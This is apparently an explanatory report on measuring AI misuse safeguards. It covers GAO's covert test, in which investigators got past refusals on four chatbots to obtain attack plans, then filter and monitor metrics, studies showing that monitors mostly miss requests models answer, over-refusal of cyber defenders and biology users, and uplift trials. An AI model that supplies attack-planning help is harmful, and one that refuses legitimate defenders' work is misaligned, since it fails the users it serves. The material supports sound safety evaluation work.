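A covert test avoids one weakness of a bounty, because the developer can't prepare for it or treat the testers differently. GAO, the US congressional auditor, has long tested government bodies this way. *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2007 account of that work, describes investigators who posed as employees of a licensed company and took radioactive material across both US land borders. These tests show how defences perform under "live" conditions, and the investigators brief the tested body afterwards.

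GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) applies the method to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI, and the agency published the report on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says GAO chose the four using survey and web traffic data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4, Grok 4 and models from the GPT-5 series, all available to ordinary customers at the time.

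The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosive attack and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They tested each platform once. All four applied safeguards by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common methods, and in under 12 hours each platform had supplied information that GAO judged usable for planning an attack. The agency withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

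The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one expert was the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. For safety, the investigators changed some of the checks and did not test every instruction. They found that the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not claim that the attack would have worked.

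One success per platform is strong evidence that people with the investigators' skills could beat the safeguards on these versions in less than a day, but weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Even if the four tests were independent draws from a single population of chatbots, four successes would be compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 47%.

### The companies' objections

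According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with anything else, so the test could not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the system than without it. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

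The objection is sound, and GAO's own findings make it more important. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet. GAO thought the danger was speed, because the platforms took hours to produce plans that "could have taken weeks or months". It also thought they could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Both claims are plausible, but GAO didn't measure either. It could have done so by giving similar investigators the same scenarios and 12 hours with only a search engine, then having experts grade both sets of plans without knowing which plans were made with AI.

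Anthropic also objected that GAO had run too few trials, all at a single point in time, and that nobody could compare platforms tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed with these objections. Random assignment had kept the investigators from choosing an easier scenario for a platform they expected to fail, but with two platforms in each group, they could not tell whether a result reflected the strength of the platform or the difficulty of its scenario. Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes that any single one can fail.

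OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' replies, outside sources and their own experience, so some of a plan's quality may have been their own work. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is enough to show that the safeguard failed, but not how far a less experienced person would have got, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with experience. When Senator Hassan said that a terrorist can "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours, she was assuming that the terrorist would do as well as a GAO investigator.

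OpenAI also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that it refused the prompts behind the three original responses that OpenAI judged to have fallen short of its policies. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. A replay is also an easy test to pass, because the investigators had chosen their requests in light of the older model's replies. Against Astra they would have seen the refusals and tried something else, so the replay doesn't show how long it would take to find new prompts that work.

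Three responses out of 325 is less than 1%, which illustrates how a safeguard can fail despite a low failure rate. FedScoop describes a similar case in a discussion between GAO and an unnamed company. The company counted more than 300 prompts, of which a third produced benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after. An average over prompts is useful for describing how the model treats users in general, but a patient attacker can ignore every refusal, so the relevant result for such an attacker is whether the whole session succeeded.

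SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it varies its moderation and that the paid, US-based accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, the test may understate the resistance some other users would meet. But an offender could get a paid account without much difficulty, and would have a reason to buy one after learning that such accounts meet less resistance. A further test could run the same scenario from several types of account and compare the effort each required.

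All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. They may have, but the covert test cannot confirm it, and a second covert test would be stronger evidence than the companies' own statements.

GAO learned less about monitoring than about refusals. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. A late suspension does not stop a user from carrying out a plan they have already copied. The suspension might still help if the company also alerted the police before the attack, but a test with a fictitious attacker shows little about what the police would do.

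### Comparing many models

A benchmark puts the same requests to every model, so it allows the comparisons that GAO's design ruled out. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services, has run one on more than 130 models. It tested one open model both with its safeguards and with them removed, and the version without them scored worse. The two versions share an underlying model, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do, so the safeguards are the most likely cause of the difference.

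Red teaming can overstate the safety of models that anyone can download. A team might spend hundreds of hours failing to get a harmful answer from such a model, while an offender could skip that work by using a copy with the safeguards removed, if one were available. The relevant measure for an open model is the smaller of the effort needed to bypass its safeguards and the effort needed to remove them.

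Standard requests allow broad testing, but they do not adapt. A human attacker changes approach after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did, while a benchmark usually proceeds to the next question. A good score therefore shows that a model resists the requests in the set, but it does little to prevent the false confidence that a replay can produce, particularly if developers can train their models on similar requests.

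### From a beaten safeguard to harm

An attack test cannot show how many offenders would choose the same aim and tool as the testers, who start with both already chosen. Suppose two services each take an expert ten hours to break, but five people a year seriously try to break the first and 5,000 try to break the second. The dangers are very different even though the test results are the same. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Cases like these show that some offenders do try to misuse AI, but a red team could not have produced this evidence, which comes from investigations of real crimes.

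The number of people a safeguard stops depends on how long offenders persist as well as how much effort is needed to beat it. An extra seven hours of work might discourage nearly everyone with a passing impulse but almost nobody who has planned an attack for a year. To estimate risk from the hours testers needed, a developer also needs evidence or assumptions about offenders' persistence, which can't be inferred from the testers' own.

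An attack test also cannot show how much harm a safeguard prevents, because blocked offenders may find help elsewhere. If all four chatbots had kept refusing, GAO's investigators could still have used a search engine.

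## Measuring filters and monitors on labelled requests

Unlike red teaming, a labelled test measures how often a filter catches ordinary harmful requests and how often it interferes with legitimate ones. The tester collects requests already labelled as harmful or legitimate, runs the filter on all of them and compares its decisions with the labels.

Most filters give each request a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the filter flags the request. Two rates describe the result:

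recall = harmful requests flagged ÷ all harmful requests

false positive rate = legitimate requests flagged ÷ all legitimate requests.

Lowering a filter's threshold tends to raise both its recall and its false positive rate, so neither rate is very informative alone. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%. To compare filters fairly, testers often set each one to the same false positive rate. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares filters after adjusting each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

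Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random legitimate one. It summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that would block too much legitimate traffic to be usable. A filter can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss half of the harmful requests at a usable threshold.

### Why most flags are false alarms

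Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter flags 90 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful.

If h is the share of all requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are harmful = rh ÷ (rh + f(1 − h)).

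When h is tiny, lowering the false positive rate matters far more than gaining the last few points of recall. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten correct flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 wrong ones.

The last row of the table uses the rates of a real filter, PolyGuard-8B. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters and found that PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

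| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Legitimate requests flagged (of 999,900) | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% recall, 0.01% false positives | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| PolyGuard-8B's rates in *TRACE* | 90 | 91,091 | 0.1% |

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, 91% of PolyGuard-8B's flags would be correct. That share would be lower on the live service because harmful requests would be much rarer there, even though the filter itself would be no worse.

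A filter with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag leads only to a closer look. The first filter in the table narrows a million requests to about 10,000, which include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind for Google's models. A classifier that needs little compute settles the clear cases, and a language model that needs more compute reads those that score between two thresholds. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 harmful requests and about 100 legitimate ones. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both checks will often flag a legitimate question that resembles a harmful one.

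Showing that a false positive rate is very low also takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 30,000 legitimate requests with no flags to support the claim that the rate is below 0.01%. The set of harmful requests can be smaller, but not tiny. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%, even if those 100 are a random sample of the harmful requests it will face.

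### The choice of requests

Labelled requests are seldom a random sample, and a filter's recall can change greatly from one collection to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 and found that it flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set, but only 54% of the attempts to hijack an AI agent in another set, AgentDojo. The false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. Meta designed the filter to recognise harmful content, and an instruction that hijacks an agent need not contain any.

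The filters rank differently on medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, with false positive rates of 6.4% and 1.3% respectively. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 46% of harmful queries, but it wrongly blocked just 0.1% of benign ones. Based on these results, a developer would choose ShieldGemma as the main defence, but could add OpenAI's filter to an existing system without blocking many legitimate questions from patients and doctors.

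The false positive rate depends just as much on which legitimate requests are in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. An average over all users would hide how often the classifiers wrongly flag a working chemist's requests.

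*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that the hardest real cases lie near the boundary of what a policy allows, and that many artificial test and training sets contain too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding more of these requests makes a test harder but less typical of real traffic. Google's probe study measures false positives separately on random traffic and on prompts chosen because they tend to set filters off. The first figure indicates how many requests the filter will block in total, and the second how often it will block people who have good reasons for asking such questions.

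### What a filter adds to refusals

Recall counts all harmful requests equally, but a filter is usually used with a model that refuses many of them anyway. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the filter misses it. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. Filter A flags only the 900 that the model refuses, so it has 90% recall but prevents no harmful answers. Filter B has only 30% recall, but the 300 requests it flags include 80 of the 100 that the model answers, so it prevents 80 harmful answers.

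Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested for this problem with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. He sent each request eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. This criterion fits an offender who is willing to try again. He then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests from WildChat. Four monitors read the request's text, and three read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

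Karne tested three wordings of each request, all with the same aim. The model answered one wording most often, in 340 of the 647 cases, and the table gives the results for that wording.

| Monitor | What it reads | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
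| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught more of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. WildGuard's AUROC was 0.96, yet it missed more than half of the answered requests. The attention probe had the best recall in the table on refused requests, so a developer who looked only at those would choose it, even though its recall on answered requests was among the worst.

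Part of the gap may arise because the model answered milder requests, which the monitors correctly let through, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Karne looked at the 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest wording but answered in another. In 297 of these cases, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when he pooled the four text monitors, although some individual monitors showed the reverse in a category.

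Flagging more requests narrowed the gap but did not close it. When Karne allowed the text monitors a false positive rate of 10%, they still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average, and missed more than a third of the 344. The gap also depends on the protected model. With Qwen3-32B, the ratios for the four text monitors ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 in the same wording, so one showed almost no gap.

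Combining two monitors helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344. Adding WildGuard and flagging a request if either monitor flagged it cut this to 108, but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.8%. At that higher rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held each pair to a combined false positive rate of 1%, no pair using this either-monitor rule beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one pair out of 21, which missed 133. All seven monitors combined missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit.

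These results come from single requests in English to two open models, with monitors that anyone can download, so they do not show how well a large developer's private filters work. They do show that such a developer could publish a high recall without establishing that its filter adds anything. Karne estimates that measuring what a filter adds takes only a few thousand sampled replies and a judge to sort them.

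Retraining can improve a monitor's recall. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on varied wordings of both harmful and harmless requests and raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%, at the same 1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic. But the retrained monitor flagged about 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), up from 0.4%. A further version halved these false alarms. In one version of the training, adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, an obvious remedy for false alarms, cut recall to about 4%. Such requests are useful in a test, but a developer who also trains on them should measure recall again.

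A filter can make a system worse at handling requests that the model would have refused. In the medical tests, filters blocked queries before the model could give its own, more considered refusal.

### Crediting the right layer

A test of a complete system can credit a filter with refusals that happened before the filter ran. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) separated the filter's refusals from these earlier ones for biology assistants. He sent models hosted by outside providers 47 sets of matched questions on the same topics, some benign and some with potential for misuse. If the provider's model refused, the refusal stood. Otherwise an added filter examined the draft answer and could allow it, attach a warning, remove parts or refuse.

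For each question, let P = 1 if the provider refused and 0 if it did not. Let D = 1 if the question got past the provider and the added filter intervened, and 0 otherwise. Then I, which is 1 if either layer intervened, is

I = P + (1 − P)D.

Mahato defines selectivity, S, as the share of risky questions with an intervention minus the share of benign ones. A system that stops every risky question and no benign one has a selectivity of 100 points, and a system that stops everything has zero. Averaging the equation over each group and subtracting gives

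S = [average of P, risky − average of P, benign] + [average of (1 − P)D, risky − average of (1 − P)D, benign].

The selectivity of the whole system equals the selectivity of the provider's refusals plus whatever selectivity the filter adds among the questions the provider didn't refuse.

The main test covered six combinations of model and filter, and two met the criteria Mahato had fixed in advance. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, one with a Gemini model as moderator and the other with a simple filter that scores words and formatting.

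| System | Risky questions stopped (of 47) | Benign questions stopped (of 47) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's route alone | 47 | 21 | +55.3 points |
| With the Gemini moderator | 47 | 23 | +51.1 points |
| With the word-scoring filter | 47 | 21 | +55.3 points |

The provider's refusals account for all of the +55.3 points. The Gemini moderator lowered the total by 4.3 points by stopping two more benign questions, and the word-scoring filter changed it by 0.0 points. Every valid verdict the moderator gave on this route allowed the answer. Its interventions came from malformed replies, which Mahato's rules counted against it.

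No risky question reached either filter, so neither could stop any in this test. The formula credits the first layer with every question that both layers would have stopped. It therefore measures what a filter adds behind this provider, and a filter that added nothing here might still be valuable behind a more permissive one. Mahato's other route, through Gemini 2.5 Flash, offers some evidence on this because the provider's refusals had no selectivity there. The same two filters added only 6.4 and 2.1 points on that route, too little to distinguish from zero with 47 sets.

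An added filter cannot undo the provider's refusals, so these also set a minimum for how often legitimate users face an intervention. Mahato had set a limit of 20% on interventions with benign questions. The two successful combinations met it on ordinary biology tasks, where they intervened in at most 3.7% of cases. He then tried them on 104 new pairs of benign and risky questions. The system with the Gemini moderator intervened on 42 of the benign questions (40.4%) and the one with the word-scoring filter on 31 (29.8%). The upper confidence bounds were 51.8% and 40.9%, so both exceeded the limit. The provider alone had refused 31 of the benign questions, so no setting of either filter could have brought the observed rate below 29.8%.

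Mahato hoped to use language models to judge what remains in an answer after a filter edits it, which counting interventions can't measure. He first tested the judges on answers he had altered in known ways. Across 7,200 judgments, the three families of judges correctly identified the direction of the change 36.1% to 59.4% of the time. He had required 90%, so none qualified, and he made no claim that the filters removed dangerous content. In a later experiment, asking about one criterion at a time and using ordered categories instead of a continuous score improved accuracy, but this did not validate the original measurement.

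Studies that rely on an automated judge also need to check it against human judgments. Karne compared his judge's labels with those of two people on 300 replies and found that the judge undercounted compliance, mostly because it classed usable harmful answers as evasions. Without this comparison, readers could not have known whether the judge overcounted or undercounted compliance.

### Refusing cyber defenders

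Over-refusal is hard to measure with invented requests, because the people who write them may not know what legitimate specialists ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams in the United States protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a false positive. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

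| Defenders' task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They refused defenders who said they were authorised 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for defenders who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. When the researchers resubmitted the refused requests without these claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because models sometimes answer a request they previously refused.

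The 12.2% figure probably overstates the refusal rate. It combines flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusal. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. In a check on 200 replies, this method classed 50% as refusals while human readers classed 35% as refusals, so the paper treats its rates as upper bounds. The differences between tasks are more reliable than the overall rate, provided the method errs about equally on each task.

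Some of these refusals may also not have been mistakes. One student asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, for use in a competition try-out. The setting makes the request legitimate, but the model had only the text, and an attacker could have typed the same words. No filter can distinguish identical requests from the text alone. Verified access, as in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, supplies information that the text lacks.

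Of the three models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three date from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate requests. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts, with safer responses to harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals, in a test on difficult requests from real use and red teaming.

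Some developers deliberately choose a high false positive rate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. A retrained classifier later cut the number of blocked biology queries by about 85% in the company's tests. Raising the threshold would also have reduced that number, so the figure shows a better classifier only if recall held up. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no recall figure. Fable passes blocked queries to a less capable model, so a false positive harms the user less than a refusal would.

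### From the test set to a live service

The proportion of harmful requests is set in advance in a labelled test, but the developer of a live service has to estimate it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer reading a random sample will have to read about 10,000 requests to find a harmful one. Reading only flagged requests is much quicker, but it never reveals the harmful requests that the filter missed. A reviewer can sample more heavily from requests that score just below the flagging threshold and weight the results to compensate, but harmful requests with very low scores will still rarely appear in the sample.

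Users often send more than one request, so the chance of flagging a user differs from the chance of flagging a single request. If errors were independent, a monitor with 24% recall would have a 94% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmful requests from the same user. That could be enough to suspend the account, but the suspension would come too late if the first answer was all the person needed. Under the same assumption, a 1% false positive rate would give a legitimate user who sends 100 requests a 63% chance of at least one flag. In practice the errors cluster, so a few users with unusual jobs would get many flags and most would get none.

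Karne's monitors missed requests even though nobody had adapted those requests to evade them. Offenders adapt their requests, so recall on live traffic can fall while recall on a fixed test set stays the same. Adding requests from recent misuse would keep the test set closer to current behaviour, but the developer can add only the cases it has detected.

Labels also give little information about harm. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals but not the systems that defenders lost because of those refusals, and Mahato does not claim that the filters he tested reduced biological risk. Recall weights every harmful request equally, however much harm the answer could do, so a filter that catches 99 requests for insults but misses one for working weapon instructions has a recall of 99%.

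## Randomised trials with human participants

A labelled test measures only the filter's decisions, so it cannot show what people do with the answers that get through. Researchers can study this with an uplift trial. They give participants a task, such as growing cells in a laboratory, and randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. If the groups' success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the difference shows how much the system helped those people with that task.

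Access to AI can also make people do worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

### Why a safeguard trial needs three groups

The standard trial measures the effect of the model, not of its safeguards. To measure both, researchers need a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards removed. The table gives invented results for such a trial.

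| Group | Tools | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Search engines and websites | 4% |
| Safeguarded model | Internet and the model as released | 5% |
| Unsafeguarded model | Internet and the same model without safeguards | 10% |

The unsafeguarded model raises the success rate by 6 percentage points compared with the internet alone (10 − 4). The safeguards lower it by 5 points (10 − 5), so users of the released model still succeed 1 point more often than people with only the internet (5 − 4).

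A standard trial of the released model would find only the 1-point difference, and readers could not tell whether the safeguards had removed a large uplift or the model had little to offer. A standard trial of the unsafeguarded model would find the 6-point difference. That trial would not measure how much help the safeguards remove, but it would give a rough upper limit. People whom the model refuses can go back to the internet, so safeguards should seldom push success below the internet-only rate, unless users waste a lot of time on refusals or misleading answers.

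*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also recommends three conditions, but they are people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. This design shows whether people add anything beyond passing on the model's answers. It does not isolate the safeguard's effect, because no two conditions differ only in whether the safeguard is on.

Choosing a task is harder in a safeguard trial than in a standard one. Researchers usually replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills. But a filter trained to recognise questions about dangerous viruses may let through questions about a harmless virus. Participants using the AI with the filter would then get the same help as those using it without the filter, and the trial would find no effect even if the filter would have stopped a real offender. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants to plan a harmful act without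 carrying it out, but experts then have to judge whether the plans would have worked.

The researchers also have to decide whether participants may use other AI systems. If they allow it, some participants will take refused requests to those systems, and the result will be closer to the safeguard's effect on harm in a world with many AI systems. Forbidding other systems excludes this displacement from the measured effect.

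### Trials close to this design

One public trial appears to have compared these three groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, including a 2024 Anthropic trial with three groups and 30 experts. The trial used both an ordinary version of Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version, the usual term for a model not trained to refuse. The paper's entry for the trial reports no significant uplift and gives no separate results for the two versions.

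With 30 people, this trial was too small to show much about safeguards. If each group had ten members and the outcome was either success or failure, even a difference of four successes in one group and none in another would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Anthropic's better-known 2025 trial had no group that used Claude with its safeguards in place. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. According to that report, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as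 high. These results suggest that Claude can help with such planning when its safeguards are removed, but the trial did not test whether the safeguards prevent this.

Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon, ran a much larger trial. They asked 527 non-experts to plan CBRN attacks on paper. In each of the four fields, one group used only the internet, a second used a pre-release model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

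The researchers counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the four extra hours of work.

Amazon then trained the model on examples that targeted the problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no figures for the retest. This before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The threshold also depends on statistical significance, so a retest with fewer participants could have fallen below it even if the model was just as helpful as before.

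### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus not known to cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

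The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

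Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose the analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

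The AI models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, and no group used the same models with them, so the trial cannot show what classifiers would have prevented. It does suggest a limit on how much a safeguard could have reduced success for these participants and tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, a safeguard that removed all of its help would lower that rate by about 30%. At the upper end of the interval, the reduction would be about 62%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for the most advanced models, which have improved since the trial.

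### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked at a computer. Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, each normally either with AI or without it. The researchers randomly assigned only this second group. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

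In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without it, or about three and a half times as often. The paper reports that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate, but it labels the 95% confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group, and when it is above 1 it is always larger than the ratio of the success rates.

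Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task, where novices with AI scored 0.534, compared with 0.582 for those without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, which probably removed much of AI's advantage in finding information.

Zhang and colleagues invited participants to write notes after each task, including about times when AI had been unhelpful, and used a language model to classify the notes. The model found signs of trouble with safeguards for 10.4% of participants with AI. The paper's most quoted finding about safeguards is that the other 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information. The researchers did not ask participants about safeguards, so this figure may include people who met a refusal and did not mention it.

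The classification also looks unreliable. The language model recorded "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of participants in the condition without AI, where there was no AI to refuse them. Taken together, the percentages for the AI condition are consistent with a total of 77 but not with any total up to 57, the number of people in the study, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. Some of the questions came from general science tests, and a good safeguard should let such questions through. The study also had no group using the same models without safeguards, so nobody knows how much better the participants would have done without them. When the researchers gave the virology task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant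 could have got round such refusals by asking another model, so the study's result may partly reflect displacement from one model to another.

### Why the results differ

The two studies can both be right because they tested different kinds of work. In the computer study, participants often needed only a correct answer from the model, and models working alone frequently outperformed the novices who used them. In the laboratory study, participants had to carry out the instructions by hand. Both groups in that study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

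The outcome measures also differed. Zhang and colleagues scored questions and tasks separately, so AI could help with one even if it failed on the next. In the laboratory trial, a single failure in the core series of tasks made the whole attempt fail. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which could cancel out their help with growing cells.

Participants' skill with AI may also have mattered. Some participants in the computer study had experience testing language models. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

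Safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference, because the computer study found the larger uplift even though its models had safeguards, while the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. Comparing the two results without accounting for the other differences between the studies would lead to the conclusion that safeguards make AI more helpful for misuse.

### How many participants a trial needs

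Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If p₁ is the success rate without a safeguard and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a safeguard that cuts success from 10% to 5%,

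n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431.

A trial with all three groups would therefore need about 1,300 people. This number rises steeply as success becomes rarer, even if the safeguard always halves the success rate.

| Success without the safeguard | Success with it | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
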